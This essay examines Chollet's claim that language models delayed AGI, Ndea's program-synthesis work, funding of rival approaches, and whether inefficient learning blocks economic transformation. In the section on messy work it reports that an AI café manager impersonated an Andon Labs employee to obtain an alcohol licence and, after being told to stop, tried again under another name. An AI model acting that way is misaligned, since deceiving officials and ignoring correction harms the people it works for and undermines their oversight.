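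In a March 2026 interview, according to Summify, Chollet argued that other approaches, such as genetic algorithms, might produce comparable breakthroughs with similar investment. He put the chance of early success for his own company's approach at about 10 to 15%. These statements fit together if research is seen as a set of separate bets. If ten neglected ideas each had an independent 12% chance of success, there would be a 72% chance that at least one succeeded, and funding one idea heavily gives up that advantage.

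This is the best case for the delay claim, but the 72% depends on untested assumptions. There may not be ten ideas as good as Chollet's, and if they share a weakness, they will tend to fail together. A comparable breakthrough would also have to come years earlier than the actual one, which is a much stronger condition than coming eventually.

### What language models contributed

Language models gave the field at least three things that program search could use: money for computation, a way to guide the search, and help with writing code.

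The money matters least, because exhaustive search gains very little from extra computation. Cheaper or more plentiful chips would not have made the 2020 solvers succeed.

Language models' role as a guide for program search matters much more, since the best solvers of this kind in 2024 and 2025 relied on them to propose programs. Chollet expected something like this. About twenty minutes after calling language models an off-ramp, he told Patel that any high-scoring ARC solution would probably need to use some aspects of them. He had also said that the field had built the memory but not the intelligence, and that intelligence without an extensive memory would not be very useful. So by his own account, the boom produced one of the two components that AGI needs.

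A defender can answer that program search doesn't need a guide as expensive as a large language model. AlphaGo's search relied on networks trained only on Go, and a modest network trained on programs might have guided a program search for a small fraction of the cost. That is possible, but small networks for guiding program search had existed for years, and progress on ARC came quickly only after people used large language models.

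Reasoning models are the greatest difficulty for Chollet's claim that large language models delayed AGI by five to ten years. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* notes that OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini were built on GPT-4o, an ordinary language model. Those reasoning models led Chollet to halve his estimate of the time until AGI, shortening it by about five years.

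OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* that a model with better pretraining learns faster from reinforcement learning because it makes fewer mistakes when it tries out ideas. Brockman has a commercial interest in this claim, but the mechanism is plausible. A model that solves one problem in ten gets a useful reward signal from a handful of attempts, while a model that solves one in a million gets almost none.

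Language models also write code for researchers in every field, including those working on alternatives to these models. How much this speeds up that research is unknown. In May 2024, in another remark that Willison quotes, Chollet warned that using language models to produce a hundred times more low-quality papers would slow science down. That worry is fair for papers, but code is easier to check because researchers can run it.

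On balance, language models more likely brought AGI closer than delayed it. The field probably did become narrower and more secretive than was good for it, and progress might have been faster if a tenth of the money had been spent elsewhere. But this criticism of how the field divided its resources doesn't support an estimated delay of five to ten years.

### Who agrees, and does Chollet still hold the claim?

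Several prominent researchers share part of Chollet's diagnosis. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). This resembles Chollet's description of a field that stopped exploring, but it doesn't imply that scaling was a waste of time.

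Yann LeCun, who now runs AMI Labs, made a harsher criticism in September 2026, saying that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) describes his alternative, which learns an internal model of its surroundings instead of predicting the next word. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom R&D World also quotes, calls the present investment a trillion-dollar bet on the mistaken idea that AGI is close. If either man is right, the money had better uses, but language models delayed AGI only if another workable approach was ready to pursue.

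Tworek shares the complaint about concentration but still expects AGI by 2029, slightly earlier than Chollet does. He thinks AGI needs continuous learning, in which a model keeps learning from what it encounters, and he regrets how few people can pursue such ideas. Brockman rejects the diagnosis. He said in 2026 that OpenAI was "70 to 80% there", and a few months later that it had arrived.

Chollet has softened the claim without clearly withdrawing it. In the March 2026 interview he accepted that scaling was producing results and driving progress, but objected that it was not the optimal path. That is a much weaker claim than saying it delayed general intelligence by five to ten years, a figure he does not appear to have repeated since 2025.

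The number returned to the news in October 2026, when *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presented the 2024 remark under a headline that left out the word "probably". The article appeared a month after Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results, so readers could easily mistake the remark for Chollet's response to them, though he had made it more than two years earlier.

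## Who is betting on program synthesis, and what have they shown?

Chollet left Google after ten years and announced Ndea with Mike Knoop in January 2025. He now runs the company, which is trying to develop the approach he thinks the field should take. Ndea's researchers have co-written two papers on small neural networks that search for programs, but the company does not appear to have published anything on the method Chollet now describes as its main project. Organizations that use language models to write the programs have produced the larger results.

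### Ndea's goal and resources

Ndea's name combines the Greek words *ennoia* (intuitive understanding) and *dianoia* (logical reasoning). Its first goal is to merge deep learning with program synthesis. After that it wants AGI to serve as a "factory for rapid scientific advancement", according to its Y Combinator profile, *Ndea*. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, took the company into its winter 2026 programme. The profile lists 15 staff and no product.

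Ndea does not appear to have disclosed its funding. SiliconANGLE (2025) could not establish at the launch whether the company had raised any money. Knoop left his job as Zapier's head of AI to work on Ndea but stayed on Zapier's board. The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* lists Cognition, which sells a coding agent that runs on language models, among his investments, so he has also invested in the rival approach.

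In recruitment text reproduced by the job board Zero G Talent, Ndea compares program synthesis in 2025 to deep learning around 2012. It says that every leading laboratory has begun to explore program synthesis, but that most consider it a small part of what AGI needs. Ndea considers it as important as deep learning. The comparison is generous, because in 2012 a deep network clearly beat its rivals in the main image-recognition contest, whereas program search lost the ARC contests of 2024 and 2025 to test-time training.

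### Symbolic descent

Chollet's plan changed between 2025 and 2026. In a 2025 talk that The Decoder reported on, he proposed a hybrid of deep learning and program search. In March 2026, on the Y Combinator podcast episode *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*, he described replacing deep learning's foundations altogether.

Ndea wants to find a short symbolic model, such as a formula or a program, that explains the data, instead of fitting a network's weights to it. According to Summify, it follows the minimum description length principle, which holds that the shortest model of some data is the most likely to generalize. In the principle's standard form, the best model is the one with the smallest total length, counting both the model and the corrections needed to recover the data exactly.

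Suppose you have 1,000 measurements of how far a dropped ball has fallen at known times, each taking 16 bits to store. With invented but plausible numbers, the totals are:

| Description | Bits for the model | Bits for the data, given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of the measurements | 0 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| A neural network with 10,000 weights | 80,000 | 3,000 | 83,000 |
| The formula "4.9 times the square of the time" | 50 | 3,000 | 3,050 |

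The network fits the data as well as the formula does but takes up more space than the measurements. The formula needs only two multiplications to run and keeps working for falls longer than any in the data. Chollet expects symbolic models to have the same advantages generally: less training data, less computation at inference and better generalization.

Explicit rules suit a falling ball, but they do far worse at perception. As Chollet's 2019 paper warned, the shortest rule that fits a few examples is also often wrong. A learner that works from very little data would therefore have to keep several candidate rules instead of only the shortest.

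The harder problem is finding the short model. Gradient descent works out which way to move every weight at once, using roughly as much compute as a few runs of the network. Chollet calls his replacement "symbolic descent" and describes it as the symbolic equivalent of gradient descent. To match gradient descent, it would need a similarly efficient way to tell which change to a formula or program is worth making. Without one, a computer has to try changes and keep the good ones, as AlexNot and other program searches already do.

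Chollet's public description does not cover that signal, the language in which Ndea writes its models, the computation the method uses, or results on any test. His estimate of a 10 to 15% chance of early success is therefore the only available measure of how well the work is going, and he is not a neutral judge.

Chollet also suggested that AGI might turn out to be a codebase of under 10,000 lines working on a large knowledge base. If so, the size of today's models would be a poor guide to how much computation AGI needs, though building the knowledge base might itself require a great deal.

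### Ndea's two papers

Empirical Health matched papers at three leading conferences to start-ups by the authors' stated affiliations and found two from Ndea (*20+ YC startups have recently published machine learning research*, August 2026). Clément Bonnet of Ndea co-wrote both with Matthew Macfarlane of the University of Amsterdam, and Google donated computing time for them.

Macfarlane and Bonnet (2024), in *Searching Latent Program Spaces*, describe the Latent Program Network, which represents a program as a list of 256 numbers instead of as code. It handles an ARC puzzle in three steps:

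1. One network, the encoder, reads each example and guesses the 256 numbers. The system averages the guesses.
2. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers, while all the weights stay fixed, until a second network, the decoder, reproduces the example outputs as well as it can.
3. The decoder applies the adjusted numbers to the test input.

The system had 178 million weights and trained for two days. At test time it adjusted only 256 numbers. On the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, it solved 7.75% with the least adjustment and 15.5% with 10,000 times as much computation, and nearly all of the gain came from the first hundredfold increase. Test-time training, which adjusts a whole network, peaked at 16% on a comparable network and did worse when computation was limited. CompressARC, a far smaller network with no earlier training, reached 20%.

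A list of numbers has no separate steps to rearrange, and the network was poor at combining things it had learned. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) therefore built a system that learns its own small programming language from example inputs and outputs. It writes a program as a sequence of operations in that language and runs them one at a time.

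The search treats each step of a program as a blend of operations, for instance 60% "shift by one" and 40% "shift by two". Because a blend can change gradually, gradient descent can adjust the percentages to fit the examples better. The search gradually pushes each step towards a single operation. This partly answers the argument that gradient descent has no gradual path to follow between two programs, and it is in some tension with Chollet's view that finding a short symbolic model requires something other than gradient descent.

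Macfarlane and colleagues tested the system on sequences of 20 items, always with tasks that differed from its training tasks:

| Training tasks | Test tasks | New system | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the sequence by 1 to 5 places | Shift by 6 to 10 places | 99% | 3% |
| Shift by 7 to 9 places | Shift by 1 to 3 places | 100% | 0% |
| Single operations | Two operations combined | 91% | 29% |

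One symbol in its learned vocabulary meant "shift by one" and another meant "shift by two". To shift by eight places, which it had never seen, it used four of the first and two of the second. Without the search, the same network scored 0%, 0% and 17%.

These results support Chollet's view that exact, reusable parts help a system generalize. However, the tasks are tiny and the language is very limited. An operation can't take a number as a setting, so "add 3" and "add 4" need separate symbols, and a program can't branch on a condition. On a standard set of short list-processing programs, the system was competitive with, but not clearly better than, a method trained on the correct programs. The earlier Latent Program Network did better than this system when a task reversed the usual order of operations.

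Both systems needed a lot of data to learn their vocabularies and 256-number codes. The ARC network trained on about 51 million example pairs, and the later system saw about the same number of practice tasks before it could generalize about shifting a sequence. Both adapt efficiently to a new task, but only after long, inefficient training, which is also a common complaint about language models. Symbolic descent is supposed to remove that stage too, so the two papers are evidence for the hybrid Chollet proposed in 2024 but not for his newer plan.

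### Programs that language models write

Confluence Labs, a two-person start-up, agrees with Chollet that learning efficiency is the main bottleneck, but it relies on a language model to write the programs. Its solver directs the model to write code for each ARC puzzle, lets it build on earlier attempts, and gives it a precise way to measure success. In Y Combinator's *Confluence Labs*, the founders claim a score of 97.9% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at about $12 per task. They released the code, so others can rerun it, but the public tasks may have been in the language models' training data.

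Confluence's first design principle is to make each problem resemble the language model's training data as closely as possible. This is sensible engineering, but it is nearly the opposite of what ARC is meant to reward. The founders want to move to drug design and physics, where data is scarce, but they have not yet shown results in those fields.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is the best-known program synthesis project from a large laboratory. A person supplies a program that scores proposed solutions. Google's Gemini models then suggest changes to existing code, the scoring program runs each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than in the method mathematicians had derived from a 1969 result. Google also reported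 testing AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems, where it matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it on about 20%.

Outsiders can verify the matrix result by working through the algebra, but not Google's claim that AlphaEvolve recovered 0.7% of the computing capacity in its data centres.

AlphaEvolve is strong evidence that a language model and an automatic checker can find programs that people had missed. It provides little evidence about learning from a few examples, because its scoring program defines success, whereas an ARC solver has to generalize from its examples. DeepMind built AlphaEvolve to discover algorithms and did not present it as a design for general intelligence.

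Recursive applies a similar loop to AI research. Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA* (2026) describes the company's internal system, the Eureka Machine, which proposes research ideas, writes the code, tests it and decides what to try next. Recursive says a small team used it to build Flint, a programming model that runs on a laptop, in under four months. Richard Socher, Recursive's chief executive, told *Wired* that AI made and improved almost every aspect of the process.

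Recursive reports that Flint scores 89.7% on SWE-bench Pro v2, a test of realistic programming tasks. Outsiders can check that score because the company published Flint's weights, but they can't easily check how much of the work people did. Flint is also an ordinary neural network, so here the search over programs is used to improve deep learning, not to replace it.

### How much money is behind each bet

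Several new companies agree with Chollet that current models learn inefficiently. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* covers two of them. Flapping Airplanes estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, and says it may have to replace gradient descent. Core Automation, Jerry Tworek's new company, wants models that need a hundredth of the data and keep learning from experience. Neither company names program synthesis as its method. The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research* describes a third company, which, like Ndea, is aiming at scientific discovery.

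| Organization | Money | Main bet |
|---|---|---|
| Ndea | Not disclosed (15 staff) | Program synthesis and symbolic models |
| Confluence Labs | Not disclosed (2 staff) | Language models that write programs |
| Mirendil | $175 million under negotiation, March 2026 | AI for biology and materials science |
| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million raised | Learning from far less data |
| Core Automation | $500 million to $1 billion sought | Continuous, data-efficient learning |
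| Recursive | $650 million raised, at a value of $4.65 billion | AI that does AI research |
| OpenAI | $40 billion round announced in March 2025 | Language models |

That OpenAI round was more than 200 times what Flapping Airplanes raised. One interpretation is that investors are neglecting a good idea. The experiments in Ndea's two papers ran on donated computing time, and its ARC network was about a thousandth the size of the GPT-3-era language model it outscored. Nobody knows how well such systems would perform with a large budget.

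The other reading is that investors have looked at program synthesis and judged it unpromising. A general fear of unproven methods can't explain why it has attracted so little disclosed money, since Flapping Airplanes raised its money for research that might mean abandoning gradient descent. But Ndea may have raised more than it has disclosed, or may not have asked for more.

I don't think the gap is good evidence for either reading. Scaling laws let a company that trains language models predict fairly well what another billion dollars will buy. No one has a comparable way to predict returns on a symbolic learner, so it would attract less money even if it had the same chance of leading to AGI. The table also understates how much the field spends on program search, because the large laboratories include their work on it, such as AlphaEvolve, in their general AI budgets.

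### Have reasoning models absorbed the idea?

In announcing a research summit with MIT in October 2026, ARC Prize described leading systems as "increasingly neither purely deep learning nor purely symbolic". Commercial models with code tools already do most of what Greenblatt's solver did, so a start-up that offers only the same capability has little to sell.

According to Summify, Chollet says coding agents succeed because tests can verify code automatically, which gives laboratories a reliable training signal, and not necessarily because the models have more fluid intelligence. He also insists that program synthesis at Ndea has nothing to do with generating code, since its purpose is to rebuild machine learning from the bottom up. The distinction is fair, because a language model that writes Python still learned to do so from an enormous amount of text, and symbolic descent is meant to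 remove that need.

The laboratories have largely adopted the guided search that Chollet proposed in 2024, though their models still lack its growing library. They have not adopted symbolic descent, which would be hard to do while its details remain unpublished. In 2024 a new method could have distinguished itself by solving ARC puzzles at all, but because of the laboratories' progress, a symbolic learner now has to match models that already solve them, using much less data or computation.

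## Could AI transform the economy without learning efficiently?

AI may be able to transform the economy without learning efficiently, though a system that needed far less data would still be useful. Efficient learning is part of ARC Prize's definition of AGI, but to transform the economy, AI has to do enough valuable work cheaply enough. Whether systems that learn inefficiently can do that is an empirical question.

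### Automation and intelligence

In 2024 Chollet told Patel he had been saying for years that scaling up deep learning would keep producing useful results but would not lead to AGI, because "automation is not the same as intelligence". He compared intelligence to finding a route across a partly hidden map in a strategy game. A player with a complete, unchanging map could memorize every route instead of finding one.

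By March 2026 he had a more practical way to distinguish the two. According to Summify, he thinks current methods suit code and other fields where a computer can formally verify an answer, which would include much of mathematics. He also attributes the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores to training with automatic checks.

Checking matters so much because a model can practice on millions of attempts if a program can grade each one. Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", made a related point to Patel in the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, saying that the consequences of a step in mathematics can be calculated, but a learner in the physical world has to discover them by trying.

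AI can also produce new results in fields where answers can be checked. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, a famous puzzle in geometry. According to Wiblin, it listed the possible ways to disprove the conjecture and worked through them until one succeeded, using a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. A human mathematician had tried the same approach but gave up because it was so laborious. The necessary ideas were already in the literature, so the result may owe more to wide knowledge and persistence than to fast learning. Mathematicians still count it as a discovery, which suggests that a system that learns slowly can produce some new results.

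### Spreading the cost of practice

Suppose a person needs 1,000 hours of practice to learn a skill, and an AI system needs 10,000 times as much, or 10 million hours. If both started with equal priors, the system would score far lower than the person on Chollet's formula. But a company can copy the trained system almost for free, while every new person has to learn the skill from scratch. Across a million copies, the system's practice comes to 10 hours per copy, a hundredth of what one person needs.

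| Copies using the skill | Practice per copy, compared with one person's |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 times as much |
| 100 | 100 times as much |
| 10,000 | The same |
| 1,000,000 | One hundredth |

If an AI needs 10,000 times as much training as a person to learn a skill, it breaks even when 10,000 copies use that skill. Many skills are used by far more people than that, including writing software and preparing accounts.

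Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who built one of the 2024 ARC solvers, called this kind of strategy "learn once deploy many" in a reply to a June 2025 essay by Patel (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He expects AI to make up for poor learning efficiency with such methods, and to automate AI research before it can learn on the job as efficiently as the best people.

The calculation assumes that 10 million hours of practice are available, that every copy needs the same skill, and that the skill lasts. That much practice is easy to get for code but impossible to get for surgery on real patients. A company that has to retrain every month pays the whole cost twelve times a year. An assumption can also fail only in part. Chollet told Patel that a self-driving car trained in the San Francisco Bay Area would fail in London, where people drive on the left. The maker would have to pay for another round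 of training, but every car in London could then share it.

### Skills that belong to one workplace

Patel's main reply is that much of what people learn at work is useful in only one place. In a December 2025 essay that Grilo (2026) reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a dinner where a biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel argues that nobody would find it worthwhile to build a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small task. He accepts that training a model once makes sense for common tools such as web browsers.

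Amortisation can offset some of this inefficiency. Suppose a job takes a person 2,000 hours to learn, of which 1,800 cover skills shared by the whole occupation and 200 cover one employer's way of doing things. A system that is 10,000 times less efficient needs 18 million hours for the shared part, or 18 hours per copy across a million copies. The local part takes 2 million hours, and only one copy uses it. To learn the whole job in 2,000 hours per copy, the system could be at most about 10 times less efficient than the person at the local part. If an hour of machine practice costs a tenth as much as an hour of a person's time, the system could be about 100 times less efficient at the local part and still cost no more to train than the person.

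The economy could therefore change without AI learning as efficiently as people do, but for jobs like this one, AI would have to learn with far less than 10,000 times a person's practice. Feedback may limit it more than machine time does. Even at 100 times a person's practice, the system would need 20,000 hours of experience with one employer's habits, and no manager could give that many corrections.

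Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, gives a more general reason to expect local learning to matter. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any mind or simulation, so an agent can only approximate it and has to keep adjusting to the part it currently occupies. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Training it on artificial data would require someone who understood the problem well enough to produce that data, but a drone that learned from its own flights would not need that expert.

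### The dispute over continual learning

In his June 2025 essay, Patel called the lack of continual learning, or learning on the job, a huge problem for language models. He asked readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after their first mistake and giving written notes to the next, who has to play without any practice. He argued that rewriting a model's prompt is much like this, and that the models he tried using to edit transcripts and pick out clips never improved the way his human editors did.

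Patel mostly complains that models don't retain what they learn, which is a different problem from learning inefficiently. He found that a model began to make good suggestions after he had rewritten several paragraphs of an essay, but lost this understanding when the session ended. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 later showed that a model can learn quickly within a session, but each game is short. A system could learn as fast as a person over an hour and still be a poor employee if it started each week with only its notes.

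An AI that learns inefficiently may still be able to transform the economy by keeping notes. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it doesn't change. For instance, the model could save its corrections in files and read them before each task. Patel doubts that this works well outside programming, because much of what a skilled worker knows is hard to put into words. Even in programming, he found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would undo an improvement after condensing its history, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

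Sutton wants the model's weights to change. Updating the whole model after each new example damages what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Javed says that Cursor, a coding-tool company, avoids this by collecting data from many users and updating its model in batches. That helps with what users have in common but does little for one user who wants to teach the model something specific.

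Sutton and Javed have founded Oak Lab to find a better method. They want each weight to have its own learning speed, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. Ordinary training starts from random weights and gradually loses their variety, so their algorithm, continual backprop, keeps adding a few new random units. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable", but the work isn't finished, and he hopes to complete it over the next couple of years. Javed doesn't think anyone could add the method to an existing model, because the network has to learn how to learn during its original training.

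Greenblatt sees a smaller gap between human and AI learning. He thinks people learn at work by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. AI is worse at judging its own results and gets less out of each adjustment, but it is improving at both. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggests that training on many different tasks might itself teach models to learn. If so, models trained on more tasks should pick up a new one faster after release, without further training.

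Patel also notes that AI companies pay for environments where models practice web browsing and spreadsheets, which he thinks would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a company that expects continual learning in three years still has customers to serve until then.

### Clean and messy work in 2026

The long software tasks that leading models now complete are the best recent evidence that inefficient learning may suffice. Wiblin says that coding agents became reliable around December 2025 even though, as far as he could tell, nobody had made progress on continual learning. Scaling and reinforcement learning seem to have been enough. He also cites a Redwood Research analysis which found that a successful AI run costs about 3% as much as paying a person to do the same work, and that this ratio has held steady as the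 tasks have grown.

Even among clearly specified tasks like these, a model with a 50% overall success rate does much better on some than on others. According to Wiblin, METR's rule of thumb is that when models succeed half the time on a set of tasks, they complete a third of them every time, a third sometimes and a third never. Repeated attempts help with the tasks they sometimes complete, but an employer still needs someone to do the ones they never complete.

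Results get worse as the work becomes less well defined. Wiblin collected these by early July 2026:

| Test | Kind of work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Well-specified tasks from 44 professions | Graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
| Vending-Bench 2 | A simulated vending-machine business that starts with $500 | About $10,000, while the designers think a good human player could pass $60,000 |
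| AA-Briefcase | A month of work with messy files and competing demands | The best model met every requirement of a task about 3% of the time |
| Andon Labs' café in Stockholm | A real business under an AI manager | Its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |

None of these is a clean measurement. AI systems did the recent GDPval grading, and most new cafés lose money under human managers too. It's also unclear how many of the failures come from poor learning. The café's AI manager pretended to be an Andon Labs employee to get an alcohol licence, and after staff told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. That looks like a failure to learn from correction. But Andon Labs' AI-run shop in San Francisco struggled mainly because its manager gave almost no thought to long-term strategy, which better learning might not fix. In 2025, Greenblatt made the same point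 about most useful tasks, where he thought models were more often simply confused.

Judging by revenue, AI is still far from transforming the economy. Patel wrote in December 2025 that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude smaller. By July 2026, Wiblin put the industry's revenue at over $50 billion a year, with OpenAI and Anthropic on course for a combined annual rate above $200 billion by the end of the year. $200 billion would be at most 2% of those wages. Reaching that level would be the fastest growth any industry of that size has seen, but not yet a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

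The laboratories' own research is a mixed case because it includes writing code, which can be checked, and choosing what to investigate, which cannot. Wiblin reports Anthropic's figures that Claude writes 80% of the code the company adopts and that each employee ships eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Claude's success rate on hard, open-ended programming tasks rose from 10% to about 75% in nine months. Anthropic also looked at cases where its staff thought they had taken a wrong research direction, and found that Claude Mythos would have suggested a better one 64% of the time. Where staff thought they had chosen well, it would have suggested a better one 20% of the time. AI systems judged which directions were better.

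Producing eight times as much code speeds up research by less than eight times, because programming is only part of the work. If programming takes 40% of a project's time and becomes eight times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.5 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed if programming took up half the time. Anthropic's own capability index is consistent with this. It jumped with Mythos and then seemed to return to its earlier rate of growth, although staff were using Mythos heavily. Two data points can't settle the question, but they give no sign yet that automated coding has sped up progress overall.

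### What this means for forecasts

Whether inefficient learning delays transformative AI depends on what kind of work AI must automate. If it is enough to automate skills that many people share and whose results can be checked, more computation can substitute for better learning. Compute-based forecasts then remain reasonable, as long as they include the extra computation that inefficient learning requires.

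Growth in computation can make up for only so much inefficiency in learning. In his June 2025 essay, Patel estimated that frontier training computation was growing more than fourfold a year and argued that chips, power and money would not allow this beyond 2030. Four more years of fourfold growth, from the end of 2026, would multiply the supply by about 256. A 10,000-fold shortfall would take more than six and a half years to close, and by then growth would have slowed. Patel's December essay cites an estimate by Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, that reinforcement learning needs about a million times more computation for a gain comparable to one generation of GPT models. At fourfold growth, that would take ten years. Better algorithms shorten these times, and companies can move computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so the figures are only a rough guide.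 They suggest that computation can make up for a moderate handicap in learning much more easily than for an enormous one.

If transformation instead requires AI to take over whole jobs, including their local and unchecked parts, efficient learning becomes a constraint. Patel's forecasts reflect this. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work by 2032. He thought that if progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He also expected a sudden jump in value once systems could learn on the job, because copies doing different jobs could pool what they learned.

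Greenblatt's estimates indicate how large that jump might be. He estimates that a human brain performs around 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime and that large training runs would soon use 10²⁷, more than 3,000 times as many. A system that learned as much as a person from the same amount of computation could fit thousands of lifetimes of learning into one run. Adding this efficiency late, when computation is plentiful, would therefore produce a more abrupt change than adding it early.

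AI might also learn to learn efficiently by automating AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, told Patel he saw even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's estimate. He expects AI to automate programming first, then the rest of AI research, and to find better learning methods soon afterwards. Until then, he imagines companies retraining their models weekly, and then daily, on data from real work. Patel finds it very implausible that AI could find these methods, because a system without a child's ability to learn would have to solve a problem that researchers have worked on without success for most of a century.

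Patel's objection is weaker than it first appears, because inventing a learning method is easier to check than running a café. A researcher can measure whether a new method learns unfamiliar tasks from fewer examples. The tests are expensive, though, especially if Javed is right that each promising method needs a new model trained from scratch. Wiblin thinks a company that replaced all its staff with AI might progress 10 or 20 times as fast, or only twice as fast because computation for experiments would still be scarce.

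How much automation speeds up research strongly affects when the missing idea arrives. Suppose that at the end of 2026 the idea is ten years of ordinary research away, and that AI takes over the research at the end of 2028, with eight years of work remaining. The idea would arrive at the end of 2032 if automation doubled the pace, and in late 2029 if it multiplied the pace by ten. At the faster pace, an idea that needed twenty years of ordinary research instead of ten would arrive only about a year later.
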